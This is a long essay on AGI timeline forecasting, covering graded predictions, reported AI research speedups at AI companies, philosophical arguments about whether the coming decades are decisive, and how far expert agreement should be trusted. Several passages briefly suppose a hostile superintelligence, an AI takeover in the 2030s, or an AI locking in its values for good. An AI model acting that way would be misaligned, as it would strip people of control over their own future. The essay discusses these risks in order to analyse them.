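Some well-known forecasts failed because AI progressed more slowly than predicted. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had resolved five prominent predictions and counted only the one about Olympiad gold as a success. The four failures were Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, Dario Amodei's that it would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's about AI agents. The site focuses on the most attention-grabbing claims, so one in five is not a typical success rate.

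Altman predicted that in 2025 the first agents "may" join the workforce and "materially change the output of companies", as quoted in Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026). The word "may" makes the prediction almost impossible to disprove. Intelligibberish gave it four out of ten because companies were using agents but most still struggled to get beyond trials. Amodei's forecast about code looks more late than wrong, since AI was writing most of the major AI companies' code by mid-2026. Hinton's looks wrong, because hospitals still employ radiologists five years after its deadline.

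All four failed predictions were about AI's abilities or its use at work. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, thinks the industry has been right that AI would improve very fast, which makes the lack of both growth and job losses "even more puzzling". Most forecasters, however, expected this. Todd, for example, had written that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while, and he counts that among his correct predictions.

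### Progress inside the companies

Data from the AI companies themselves are mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, double the 23% they completed in March. The October rate was still far below the 80% that Mythos Preview had achieved on METR's three-hour tasks in the spring. Results varied a lot by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models.

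Naam calculates that AI reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, or about 1/33 and 1/41 of the lengths that benchmark scores suggest. Much of that difference may arise because METR times a generally skilled programmer, while a company's own specialist might do the same job up to ten times faster. Even after adjusting for the full factor of ten, AI manages tasks only a quarter to a third as long as the benchmark scores suggest.

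At Anthropic, by contrast, AI seems to have helped research more than specialists expected. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks there and concluded that AI capabilities were improving roughly twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). If AI caused more than half of that increase, it alone sped up progress by more than 50%. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 15 to 30% for the year, according to commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

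METR's estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and at the low end Greenblatt could still be right. Outsiders also can't check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other resources explains much of the acceleration.

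### How much should this change a twenty-year forecast?

How far a forecast should move depends mainly on whether the faster progress lasts. Suppose that at the start of 2025 a forecaster expected some milestone at the start of 2050, and that AI then advanced one and a half times as fast as expected for two years. By the start of 2027, AI would have made three years' worth of the expected progress, with 22 years' worth remaining. If the pace then returns to what the forecaster assumed, the milestone arrives one year early, at the start of 2049. If the faster pace continues, the remaining progress takes 22 / 1.5, or about 14.7 years, and the milestone arrives about eight years early, in late 2041.

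Todd's experience supports the larger shift, because he expected progress to slow down again and it didn't. If AI is now speeding up its own development, the pace could rise further. An international panel reached a similar conclusion in the latest report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) summarizes the panel's view that few people foresaw today's AI even five years ago, and that the next five years should be just as surprising if the pace holds.

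Most of the forecasters' errors concern work that a computer can check, such as proofs, code and exam questions. Companies can train AI on such tasks by rewarding correct answers, which is much harder when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is correct. In METR's November tests, AI models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. If AGI depends on skills like these, faster progress in mathematics brings its date forward by less than the simple calculation implies.

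The disagreement amounts to how much likelier the recent results would be if AGI arrives by 2046 than if it doesn't. A one-in-three chance of AGI by then means odds of 1 to 2. If the results are twice as likely with AGI by 2046 as without it, the odds become even and the chance rises to 50%. If they are only 1.2 times as likely, it rises to about 38%. Epoch AI's comparison suggests that the ratio for ordinary benchmark scores is near 1.2, because people who expect HLMI early predicted those scores about as well as people who expect it late. Evidence that AI is speeding up research should count for more, since people who expect AGI soon often base their forecasts on that speedup.

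How much to correct a forecast also depends on when it was made. ESPAI's latest dates, from December 2024, need the largest correction. LEAP's experts gave their AGI dates in spring 2026, when they already knew about the Olympiad gold and the growth in revenue, so adjusting their answers for those would count the same news twice. Only later developments, especially in mathematics and inside the AI companies, are a reason to change their one-in-three figure.

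Forecasters who follow AI closely can also react too strongly to a single piece of news. According to Mother Jones, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote after METR's report on Anthropic that the intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI progress, seemed to be coming "in 2027 after all". Others in the small community that worries about AI takeover became alarmed at about the same time. Many of them were responding to the same report, and few had seen the evidence Anthropic withheld, so their new agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

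Forecasts of economic change need the least correction. Forecasters who expected AI to do well on tests but leave growth and employment almost unchanged have so far been right about the economy, even when they underestimated the test scores. The large errors in revenue forecasts are a reason to expect faster adoption than forecasters assumed, but a company can multiply its sales for several years before the effect shows up in a national economy.

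## Is there good reason to think that one period will be decisive?

AGI could arrive by 2046 without determining the long-run course of society, so the years until then would not necessarily be decisive. Long before ChatGPT, philosophers had begun to ask whether history has a decisive period and whether that period is now.

### Four arguments for a decisive period

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 he called the present "the hinge of history". In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) quotes both passages and notes that Parfit mostly asserted the claim without arguing for it.

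Parfit thought we live in a decisive period because science is giving people the power to transform or destroy themselves, and because humanity will be safer once it has spread to other planets. In a 2015 talk he added that we may be the only intelligent beings in the observable universe, in which case our extinction could prevent a civilization that would have lasted for billions of years. None of these reasons depends on AI. But Parfit's decisive period lasts for centuries, and he gave no reason to single out any twenty years of it.

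Toby Ord developed a similar view in *The Precipice* (2020). In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) explains that Ord stresses the invention of nuclear weapons, when human-made dangers first exceeded natural ones such as asteroids. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, at about one in six. According to MacAskill, almost two thirds of that risk comes from AI, so without AI Ord's figure would fall to roughly 6%.

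Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, began with economic growth. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, argues that growth of a few percent a year is close to the fastest in history and can't last. At 2% a year, after 8,200 years the world economy would have grown by a factor of

1.02^8,200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, so if the economy kept growing at its current rate, each atom would eventually have to support several economies the size of today's. Growth must therefore slow down, collapse, or speed up and reach its limits sooner.

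Some readers objected to Karnofsky that creativity could keep improving people's lives without using more material. In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, he grants that people might one day get several world-size economies' worth of value out of each atom, but only after changes far greater than any in history so far. Other readers said the issue could wait a few thousand years. He replies in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* that this is a short time for a civilization that could last billions of years.

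An era of 8,200 years is still long compared with two decades, since it contains 410 periods of twenty years. Karnofsky's argument relies on AI to narrow this era down to one century. In Cold Takes' *Most important century*, the summary of his series, he writes that the next few decades could be the most eventful of all if AI speeds up growth again, but that would not necessarily make them decisive.

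MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI could soon produce a century of technological progress within a decade. They rely on four premises:

- AI will match the combined research effort of all human researchers, which they think likely by about 2045;
- AI's research effort will then keep growing at least fivefold a year, while human effort grows by about 4%;
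- the extra effort will greatly speed up technology, despite diminishing returns;
- the new technology will force people to make important and hard-to-reverse decisions faster than institutions can handle.

They calculate that a century of progress in ten years would take a 600-fold increase in research effort, allowing for the easiest discoveries coming first and for researchers duplicating each other's work. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. If research effort grew fivefold each year for ten years, it would increase about ten-million-fold (5^10), a thousand times the higher requirement.

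That margin is less safe than it looks, because extra thinking can't speed up slow experiments such as drug trials. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that mathematics, computer science and simulation could supply most of the century's progress even if medicine made none. But a century of progress in mathematics would probably lead to fewer dangerous decisions than the same amount of progress in weapons.

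To illustrate their last premise, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that with only 24 hours to decide, the government would have chosen a much riskier course.

| Argument | Main premises | What depends on AI arriving soon |
|---|---|---|
| Parfit | People can now destroy themselves, and will be safer after settling space | Nothing |
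| Ord | Risk has been unusually high since nuclear weapons, and can fall later | Most of the estimated risk |
| Karnofsky | Growth is near its record and can't last, and AI may speed it up | The step from a long era to this century |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | AI matches human researchers, then outgrows them | Everything |

The arguments that don't depend on AI are about centuries or millennia, so anyone who thinks the years to 2046 in particular will be decisive has to rely mostly on forecasts of AI.

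### MacAskill's argument against

The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, used to argue that we probably don't live at the most influential time. He measures a time's influence by how much good a person could expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly at that time, rather than investing it for later.

Influence on this definition depends partly on knowledge. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed humanity's whole future, but had no way of knowing it, would have lived at a pivotal time without having much influence. Likewise, if an AI takeover in the 2030s were impossible to prevent, that decade would be decisive but not influential in MacAskill's sense. So his argument could be right even if the next two decades turn out to be decisive.

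He tests the claim that we are among the most influential people who will ever live, in a civilization that will one day spread to the stars. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, a randomly chosen person has a one in a hundred million chance of being among the million most influential. If a trillion trillion are still to come, the chance is one in a million trillion. He thinks we should start from odds like these before looking at the evidence.

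Strong evidence can overcome a low starting probability, or prior. Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Raising a probability from one in a hundred million to one in ten takes a Bayes factor of about ten million. A clinical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance has a factor of around 3, and statisticians call a factor of 100 "decisive". MacAskill doubts that informal arguments about future technology can provide much stronger evidence than a good trial.

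He finds the claim suspicious as well as unlikely. Any particular order of a shuffled deck is extremely improbable, but nobody doubts the shuffle when the cards come out jumbled. If they come out in perfect order, the most likely explanation is that nobody shuffled them. Likewise, people who conclude that they live in the most important moment in history should suspect a mistake in their reasoning.

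MacAskill also argues that influence has been rising. An educated European in 1600 believed in witches and werewolves, knew almost nothing about the risks to humanity's survival, and would have done more good by passing money on to us. Our descendants will probably know much more than we do, so we should expect them to have more influence.

Mogensen points out that this argument conflicts with the one about low odds, because it implies that we are more influential than anyone before us. At least 100 billion people have already lived, so by MacAskill's own method the chance of being among the million most influential people so far is at most one in 100,000.

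### How strong must the evidence be?

Karnofsky and MacAskill agree that today's growth can't last another 10,000 years. Suppose that exactly one twenty-year period in those 10,000 years is decisive. There are 500 such periods, so if all are equally likely, each starts with a chance of 1 in 500, or odds of 1 to 499. Updating on evidence means multiplying these odds by the Bayes factor, so a factor of 499 is enough to reach even odds. If the next two decades should get more weight, because more people are alive or technology is changing faster, the starting chance might be 1 in 20, and a factor of 19 would be enough.

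| Bayes factor | Starting from 1 in 500 | Starting from 1 in 100 | Starting from 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6% | 3% | 14% |
| 19 | 4% | 16% | 50% |
| 100 | 17% | 50% | 84% |
| 499 | 50% | 83% | 96% |

The probability assigned to a period before considering the evidence matters as much as the evidence itself. This starting probability also depends on assuming that the decisive period falls within these 10,000 years. If there is only a 10% chance that it does, each 20-year period starts with a probability of 1 in 5,000.

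LEAP's experts in effect give AGI a one-in-three chance of arriving by 2046. Someone who also sees a 30% chance that AGI's arrival would determine the long-run course of society should give about a 10% chance that it does so in the next two decades. Reaching 10% from a prior of 1 in 500 takes a Bayes factor of about 55, but from 1 in 20 it takes only about 2. A person who accepts the 10% must therefore think either that the evidence about AI is very strong or that the next two decades were unusually likely to be decisive even before considering that evidence.

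### Which starting probability is right?

MacAskill first published his argument in an online post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill, 2019). Ord replied in the comments that the argument depended mostly on its prior, and that MacAskill had chosen the wrong one.

Ord's main reason is that some decisive events can happen only once. If humanity goes extinct in one century, it can't go extinct in a later one, so earlier centuries deserve more weight. To put a number on this, he used a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something with an unknown but constant chance hasn't happened in *n* periods, the chance that it happens in the next one is

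1 / (*n* + 2)

Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the rule gives a 1 in 2,002 chance that the next century will be decisive. But Ord thinks we should count lives instead of years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so by that count the next century makes up about a twentieth of human history, and the chance is about 1 in 20. Another standard version of the rule gives 1 in 40.

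These figures are for a century. Twenty years would get about a fifth as much, or 1 in 100, as shown in the middle column of the table. To justify 1 in 20 for the next two decades alone, someone would have to give them even more weight, for example by arguing that they will contain a twentieth of all technological change in the 10,000 years.

MacAskill answered that Laplace's rule gives absurd results for similar questions. The first person who ever lived would have had to assign a 50% chance to being the strongest person ever, even knowing that billions would follow. If there were only three people, their chances of being the most influential would add up to 75%, although one of them must be. The result also depends on whether we start counting at the origin of our species or at the industrial revolution.

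Ord said he would use the rule only where an early event can rule out later ones, which isn't true of being strong. He conceded that, under his rule, the decisive event would almost certainly have happened already. But he found MacAskill's prior suspicious too, because it lets someone conclude that extinction this century is nearly impossible just by imagining a very long future, without learning anything about weapons or viruses. Another commenter added that a prior like MacAskill's would have given people almost no chance of reaching the moon in humanity's first million years.

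Mogensen has a different objection. Parfit thought the present was critical because humanity might not survive it, but MacAskill's version of the claim assumes that humanity does survive and goes on to fill the galaxy. If we drop that assumption, we have to average over short and long futures. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity lasts only another century, or five periods of twenty years, and a 90% chance that it lasts for 500 periods. The chance that the next twenty years are the most influential of those remaining is then

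0.1 × 1/5 + 0.9 × 1/500 ≈ 2.2%

The chance is about 1 in 46, eleven times what it would be if a long future were certain. Nearly all of the increase comes from the possibility of a short future, in which a period only has to be the most important of five. Still, if people could have prevented the extinction, those five periods would have mattered enormously.

In the 2019 post, MacAskill put the chance that this is the most influential century at between 0.1% and 1%, though he called the range "very made-up". He had started from about 1 in 100,000 and raised it because of a few general facts, such as fast economic growth and everyone still living on one planet. That increase requires a Bayes factor of between 100 and 1,000. If informal considerations like these can justify so large an update, it is hard to see why detailed evidence about AI couldn't justify another factor of ten.

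### Will the danger pass?

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, challenges a different part of the case. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he argues that getting through a century safely is often not more important when the century is more dangerous, even though it seems obvious that it would be.

In a simple model, every century carries the same risk *r* of ending humanity, so the expected number of centuries that humanity survives is (1 − *r*)/*r*. Removing all the risk from the present century only would raise that number by one.

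| Risk this century | Risk in each later century | Expected centuries | Expected if this century is safe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 1% | 1% | 99 | 100 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.01% | 8,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |

If the risk is the same every century, making this century safe adds exactly one century to the expected length of the future, whether the risk is 20% or 1%. A higher risk makes disaster now more likely, but it also shortens the future we would save, and the two effects cancel out. Making this century safe is worth far more than that only if the risk is high now and very low for a long time afterward, as in the last row. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad calls this "time of perils" hypothesis a "questionable empirical assumption".

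Parfit expected the danger to fall once people settled other planets. Settlement would protect humanity from asteroids, but MacAskill puts the annual chance of a major asteroid collision at only about one in a hundred million. A hostile superintelligence could probably follow people to another planet. In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall (2024) criticizes Thorstad but agrees that humanity can't solve the problem by dealing with one risk at a time and needs "a real game-changer".

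Safety research might be one reason to think that a single period will be decisive. In an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a richer society spends more on safety and eventually brings the risk down. But as one commenter on the online version of Thorstad's paper noted, this result assumes that safety research reduces risk exponentially, and fast enough.

A better reason to expect the danger to pass is that a superintelligent AI, or the people controlling it, might become powerful enough to prevent any later catastrophe and keep their own values in force indefinitely. MacAskill calls this "value lock-in" and associates it with Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. It would be decisive even if nobody died, because a permanent dictatorship would also fix the long-run course of society. But this reply makes the case depend on AI again, and specifically on very powerful AI.

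People can also have good reason to act on the time of perils hypothesis without believing it. Someone who gives the last row of the table a 1% chance and constant risk a 99% chance would expect a safe century to gain about 21 centuries (0.01 × 2,000 + 0.99 × 1). Thorstad makes a similar point with larger numbers. If the best ways of protecting the far future seemed 10^15 times better than the alternatives, they would still be 10^10 times better for someone who gave the hypothesis a one in 100,000 chance. The number of people working to prevent catastrophe is therefore weak evidence of how many expect the next two decades to be decisive.

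### Will intelligence grow explosively?

Thorstad also doubts that AI will improve itself at an ever faster rate. Discoveries tend to get harder as a field advances, a single slow step can hold up a whole process, and chips and electricity are limited. Each of these could end a period of rapid growth long before AI became vastly more intelligent than people.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that such a process could fizzle out. What matters is how much better AI software gets each time research effort doubles. If it also at least doubles, and keeps doing so, progress can sustain itself. Suppose instead that each doubling leads to only 0.7 of another. The total is then

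1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.7) ≈ 3.3 doublings

This makes the software about ten times better, and then progress stops unless people add more computing power or researchers. The improvement would be valuable, but it wouldn't be an explosion.

Studies of several kinds of software suggest that doubling research effort has usually more than doubled performance or efficiency. Even so, MacAskill and Moorhouse give self-sustaining growth only about even odds. The past data may also overstate the effect of research effort, because some of the progress may have come from researchers' growing computing power for experiments. METR's finding that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic shows that AI can contribute to its own development, but not that each improvement will be large enough to produce the next.

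If Thorstad is right about this, the case for a single decisive moment is much weaker, but a century of progress in a decade is still possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse's lower estimate leaves out self-sustaining growth and assumes the largest training runs have stopped growing. It still requires AI first to match human researchers and then to get steadily cheaper to run.

### Why MacAskill changed his mind

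In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said he now takes seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. His earlier argument had assumed that broad historical trends would continue and that the present was probably not unusual. Over the following years he informally compared that approach with detailed reasoning about particular technologies, and concluded that the detailed reasoning had led to better predictions. His examples were the early spread of the coronavirus, the growth of solar power and the progress of AI.

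This comparison is weak evidence, since he chose the cases himself and wished he had done it more formally. In all three, rapid growth continued. A fair test would also include technologies that people expected to take off but that didn't. He acknowledged that superforecasters didn't share many of his views.

His other, more specific reason is that AI is growing from a tiny part of the economy into a large one, which can happen only once. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the largest training runs can grow about another 10,000-fold, probably within a decade, before they run short of power or reach other limits. If computing power then grew only as fast as the world economy, at 3% a year, the next 10,000-fold increase would take more than 300 years.

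If AGI needs some unknown amount of computing power, and each further doubling is equally likely to be enough, the coming decade is as likely to bring AGI as the three centuries after it. This is a reason not to treat all 500 periods alike, and it doesn't rely on anyone's sense that the present is special. This argument is much weaker if AGI depends mainly on new ideas, which follow the growth of computing power less closely.

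### The most influential period, or an unusually important one

Much of the disagreement disappears if the claim is more modest. For a period to have even odds of being the most influential of the 500, the evidence must have a Bayes factor of 499. A place in the top ten takes a factor of 49. A place in the top tenth, which includes fifty periods, takes a factor of only 9 because the starting chance is already 1 in 10.

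MacAskill doesn't think the modest claim is enough for his purposes, because if some later time will be even more influential, people who want to do the most good should invest their money and leave it to those who live then. He adds that anyone who expects the first superintelligence to determine the entire future must also accept the stronger claim.

Those points matter to a philanthropist deciding whether to spend or save. But a government deciding whether to regulate AI can't save its influence for a distant century, and it has good reason to act if the next twenty years are merely much more important than most. Even when he was most skeptical, MacAskill accepted that there were strong arguments for thinking this century might be unusually influential.

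MacAskill lists several unusually important periods in history, including the age when the major world religions took shape, the colonial period, the writing of the US Constitution, the Second World War and the Cold War. He also imagines later ones, such as the founding of a world government or the first settlement of other solar systems. The next two decades could belong on this list without being the most important period on it.

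### Does every generation think its own time is special?

People have often believed that they were living at a turning point. More than 2,200 years ago, Li Si, an adviser to the Chinese state of Qin, urged his ruler to conquer the rival states at once because "this is the one moment in 10,000 ages". John Adams, the second US president, thought it vital to begin American institutions well because they "will not wholly wear out for thousands of years". In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wondered in *Import AI 458* how to cope with "living through the singularity" (Clark, 2026).

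MacAskill suggests several reasons why people might overestimate the importance of their own time. Current events are vivid, whereas we take past changes for granted and can't picture future ones. People who want action on a danger have a motive to exaggerate it. New technologies, including trains and bicycles, have often caused more alarm than they deserved.

But Li Si and Adams were right that they lived at an unusually important time, at least for their own countries. Qin unified China in 221 BCE, and although the dynasty soon fell, rule by emperors lasted with interruptions until 1912. The US Constitution is still in force after more than two centuries. Li Si did exaggerate in his claim about 10,000 ages.

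We can use the same 500 periods to estimate how much evidence a sense of importance provides. Suppose people in the one decisive period are certain to feel that their time is special. If people in 1% of the other periods also feel this, about six periods share the feeling, and each has a 17% chance of being the decisive one. If people in 20% of the others feel it, the chance falls to 1%. If everyone always feels it, the feeling is no evidence either way, and the chance stays at 1 in 500.

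People can also underestimate how unusual their own period is. Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) argues that most of us are "psychologically unable to truly imagine living in moving history" because we are not used to it. Someone who has only known growth of a few percent a year may think this is normal, though it is very fast compared with most of history. In *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, Karnofsky compares our situation to living on a "rocket ship that took off five seconds ago".

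Evidence that other generations lacked is much more useful than the feeling of living in a decisive period. Li Si could not have pointed to an economy doubling every few decades, weapons that might kill most of humanity, or machines that prove theorems no person had proved. But economic growth and nuclear weapons have already set the last 80 years apart, so they can't show that the next 20 years will matter more than the 20 after that. Only the evidence about AI can do that, and it is weaker if businesses and governments take decades to adopt what the laboratories build.

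## How much should expert agreement change one's own estimate?

Most people cannot judge the technical evidence about AI themselves, so they have to decide how far to trust those who can. Agreement among experts supports a claim only if they would be less likely to agree if the claim were false. *When is consensus knowledge based?*, by the philosopher Boaz Miller, uses Alvin Goldman's example of people who believe whatever a guru tells them. The agreement of a thousand such followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's own word, because they would have accepted a false statement just as readily.

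Expert agreement is much stronger evidence when the experts' opinions are independent. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet considered a group voting on a yes-or-no question, where each member has the same chance of being right, above 50%, independently of the others. He showed that the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and that its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each person is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%. If each person's chance is below 50%, the majority is less likely to be right in a larger group. At 40%, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

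The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why votes can be correlated even in a secret ballot. Voters who never speak to each other may still have seen the same evidence and learned the same methods, so when one is wrong the others are more likely to be wrong too.

Suppose the shared evidence is a good guide 80% of the time, and each voter then has a 70% chance of being right. The other 20% of the time it is misleading, and each voter has only a 40% chance of being right. A single voter is right 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4). The majority of a huge group is right 80% of the time, and adding more voters would not raise that figure, because the majority is already almost always right when the evidence is good and almost always wrong when it is misleading.

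### How many independent opinions?

A group of people who share errors is worth a smaller number of independent people, as Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed for information sources in general. If *n* people make errors of the same typical size, and any two people's errors have a correlation of *r*, the effective number of independent opinions is

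*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how far the average tends to stray from the truth. If *n* people make independent errors with variance *s*², the variance of their average is *s*²/*n*. A correlation of *r* between their errors multiplies this by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, which has the same effect as dividing *n* by that amount.

| Correlation between errors | 100 people | 2,778 people |
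|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2,778 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 97 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

If the errors in any two researchers' forecasts have a correlation of 0.1, the 2,778 researchers who answered the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) provide about as much information as ten independent forecasters. A survey of 100 would have provided about as much as nine. For a correlation of *r*, the effective number of independent forecasters can't exceed 1/*r*, however many people answer.

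The 0.1 is an assumption, because nobody can measure the correlation for AGI dates yet without knowing how wrong each date is. Wide disagreement doesn't show that the correlation is low. If every researcher's date contained a shared error of typically ten years and a personal error of typically thirty, the correlation would be 10² / (10² + 30²), or 0.1, and the dates would be scattered over many decades, much as ESPAI's are. Averaging 2,778 answers would shrink the personal errors to about seven months but would not reduce the shared ten-year error.

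Shared errors have several likely sources. ESPAI's respondents publish at the same six venues, and many of them learned the field from the same papers. They often have similar incentives, and they follow the same news, which probably explains much of the thirteen-year jump in the HLMI date around the launch of ChatGPT.

Forecasters also hear about each other's forecasts. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites research by Lorenz and colleagues in which people who could see others' predictions gave more similar answers, and the group could become less accurate. According to AI Impacts, the invitations to ESPAI link to earlier rounds, so respondents can look up previous respondents' dates before giving their own.

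Talking to other experts can also help. Miller points out that discussion exposes mistakes and that large groups can divide up the work. The *r* in the formula covers only errors, so experts who agree because they have corrected each other may have a low *r*.

The correlation between experts also determines whether their agreement should make someone more confident than they are. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn 2012) gives an example in which two slightly overconfident experts put the chance of an event at 70% and 80%. Someone who starts at 50% should move to 88% if the experts' information is independent, because each has a separate reason to think the event likely. If the correlation is 0.95, that person should move to only 76%, because the experts have almost the same reason.

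Assuming that experts are independent can make a combined estimate much worse if they are not. In Kahn's simulations with ten experts, the method that treated them as independent did as well as any other when they were independent. Its scores fell steeply as the correlation and the number of experts rose. With a correlation of 0.5, a simple average did about as well as the best methods.

### Can anyone become skilled at dating AGI?

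Ten independent opinions are of little use if none of the ten people is skilled at the task. Psychologists long disagreed about how much skill experts have. Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that the psychologists disagreed because they had studied different tasks. Those who found poor judgment had mostly looked at fields concerned with human behavior, such as clinical psychology, while those who found skill had looked at more static fields, such as physics.

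Daniel Kahneman was known for exposing errors in expert judgment, and Gary Klein for studying fire commanders with excellent intuitions. They expected to disagree when they began writing *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) together, but they agreed on two conditions for skill. The environment must contain reliable clues to what will happen, and people must have enough practice and feedback to learn them. Neonatal intensive care nurses can spot an infection before a blood test does because they have seen many infants and soon found out which ones were infected. Stockbrokers also have plenty of practice, but they lack reliable clues because a stock's price already reflects any public clue to its future.

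Armstrong and Sotala combined the findings of Shanteau and of Kahneman and Klein into a list of ten properties of tasks. They concluded in 2012 that only one clearly favored people who forecast AI, namely that everyone expects some errors. The most important of the others look like this today:

| Condition for skill | Dating AGI |
|---|---|
| Feedback | Someone who names 2046 may wait twenty years for one result, while a daily weather forecaster gets about 7,300 |
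| Repetition | AGI arrives for the first time only once |
| Predictability | Reasonable if more computing power is enough, poor if AGI needs new ideas |
| A problem that can be broken down | Possible, and some forecasters do it |

Yearly forecasts of benchmarks and revenue now give forecasters much faster feedback, but the skill they build may not help with predicting a date twenty years away. Kahneman and Klein think it is normal for experts to be skilled at one part of their work and not at another. Auditors, for instance, may be good at judging unpaid bills but bad at judging signs of fraud. Likewise, an AI researcher could be excellent at predicting which experiment will work next month but have no special ability to predict when AGI will arrive.

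Kahneman and Klein called long-term political forecasting impossible. They argued that no one could have foreseen the twentieth century, because it would have been very different if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born female. "Impossible" is too strong, since specialists later beat generalists in Tetlock's long-range forecasts of nuclear proliferation. But nothing suggests that the timing of AI is easier to forecast.

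Breaking the question down is the most practical remedy. It helps partly because human judgment is inconsistent. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from personality tests, then built a simple statistical model of each clinician. The models nearly always diagnosed new cases better than the clinicians they were based on, because a model always gives the same answer to the same facts. Respondents to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI show a similar inconsistency when they date high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor decades apart.

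A model of AI progress still relies on guesses, but it makes them explicit. A critic who rejects the five-month doubling time in the AI Futures Project's formula can substitute another and calculate a new date, which isn't possible when the date comes from a hunch.

A forecaster's confidence is poor evidence that a forecast is accurate. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Daniel Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he went on feeling sure. People are confident when their information fits together, even if it is flimsy and repetitive.

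### Does the agreement come from knowledge?

Miller argues that a consensus is good evidence only when shared knowledge is the best explanation for it. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused peptic ulcers. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the theory that bacteria were responsible, physiologists thought no bacteria could live in the stomach, and drug companies earned more from years of antacids than they could from one course of antibiotics. These largely separate causes all contributed to the same mistake. In 1984 Barry Marshall swallowed the bacteria, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics.

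Experts may also agree in public for tactical reasons. In 1956, leading geneticists hid major disagreements about safe doses when they signed a US National Academy of Sciences report on radiation. They feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject and that the public couldn't cope with uncertainty.

To rule out such explanations, Miller proposes three conditions, each of which is a matter of degree. The experts must share terms and standards of evidence. Different kinds of evidence must seem to support the same conclusion. And the experts must have varied backgrounds and interests. Climate science meets all three much better than AI forecasting does.

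| Condition | "Humans are warming the climate" | "AGI will arrive by 2046" |
|---|---|---|
| Shared terms and standards | Scientists measure the same quantities, such as average surface temperature | Definitions differ, and a change of wording can move the date by decades |
| Different kinds of evidence agree | Thermometers, satellites, ocean measurements and the physics of carbon dioxide all fit | Test scores are rising fast, while national growth and employment have barely changed |
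| Varied people agree | Researchers from many countries and several sciences | AI company staff, academics and economists have very different expectations |

Climate scientists agree on the direction and main cause of warming, but not on exact numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2021 report gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C for the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. AGI forecasters, by contrast, disagree even about whether AGI is likely this century.

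Surveys are particularly weak on Miller's first condition. The philosopher Steve Fuller calls agreement in a poll "accidental", because respondents may understand the question differently and pollsters can change the result by rewording it. ESPAI's organizers do more than most to prevent this. According to AI Impacts, they had people talk through what each question meant while taking the survey. Yet the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts remained after that testing.

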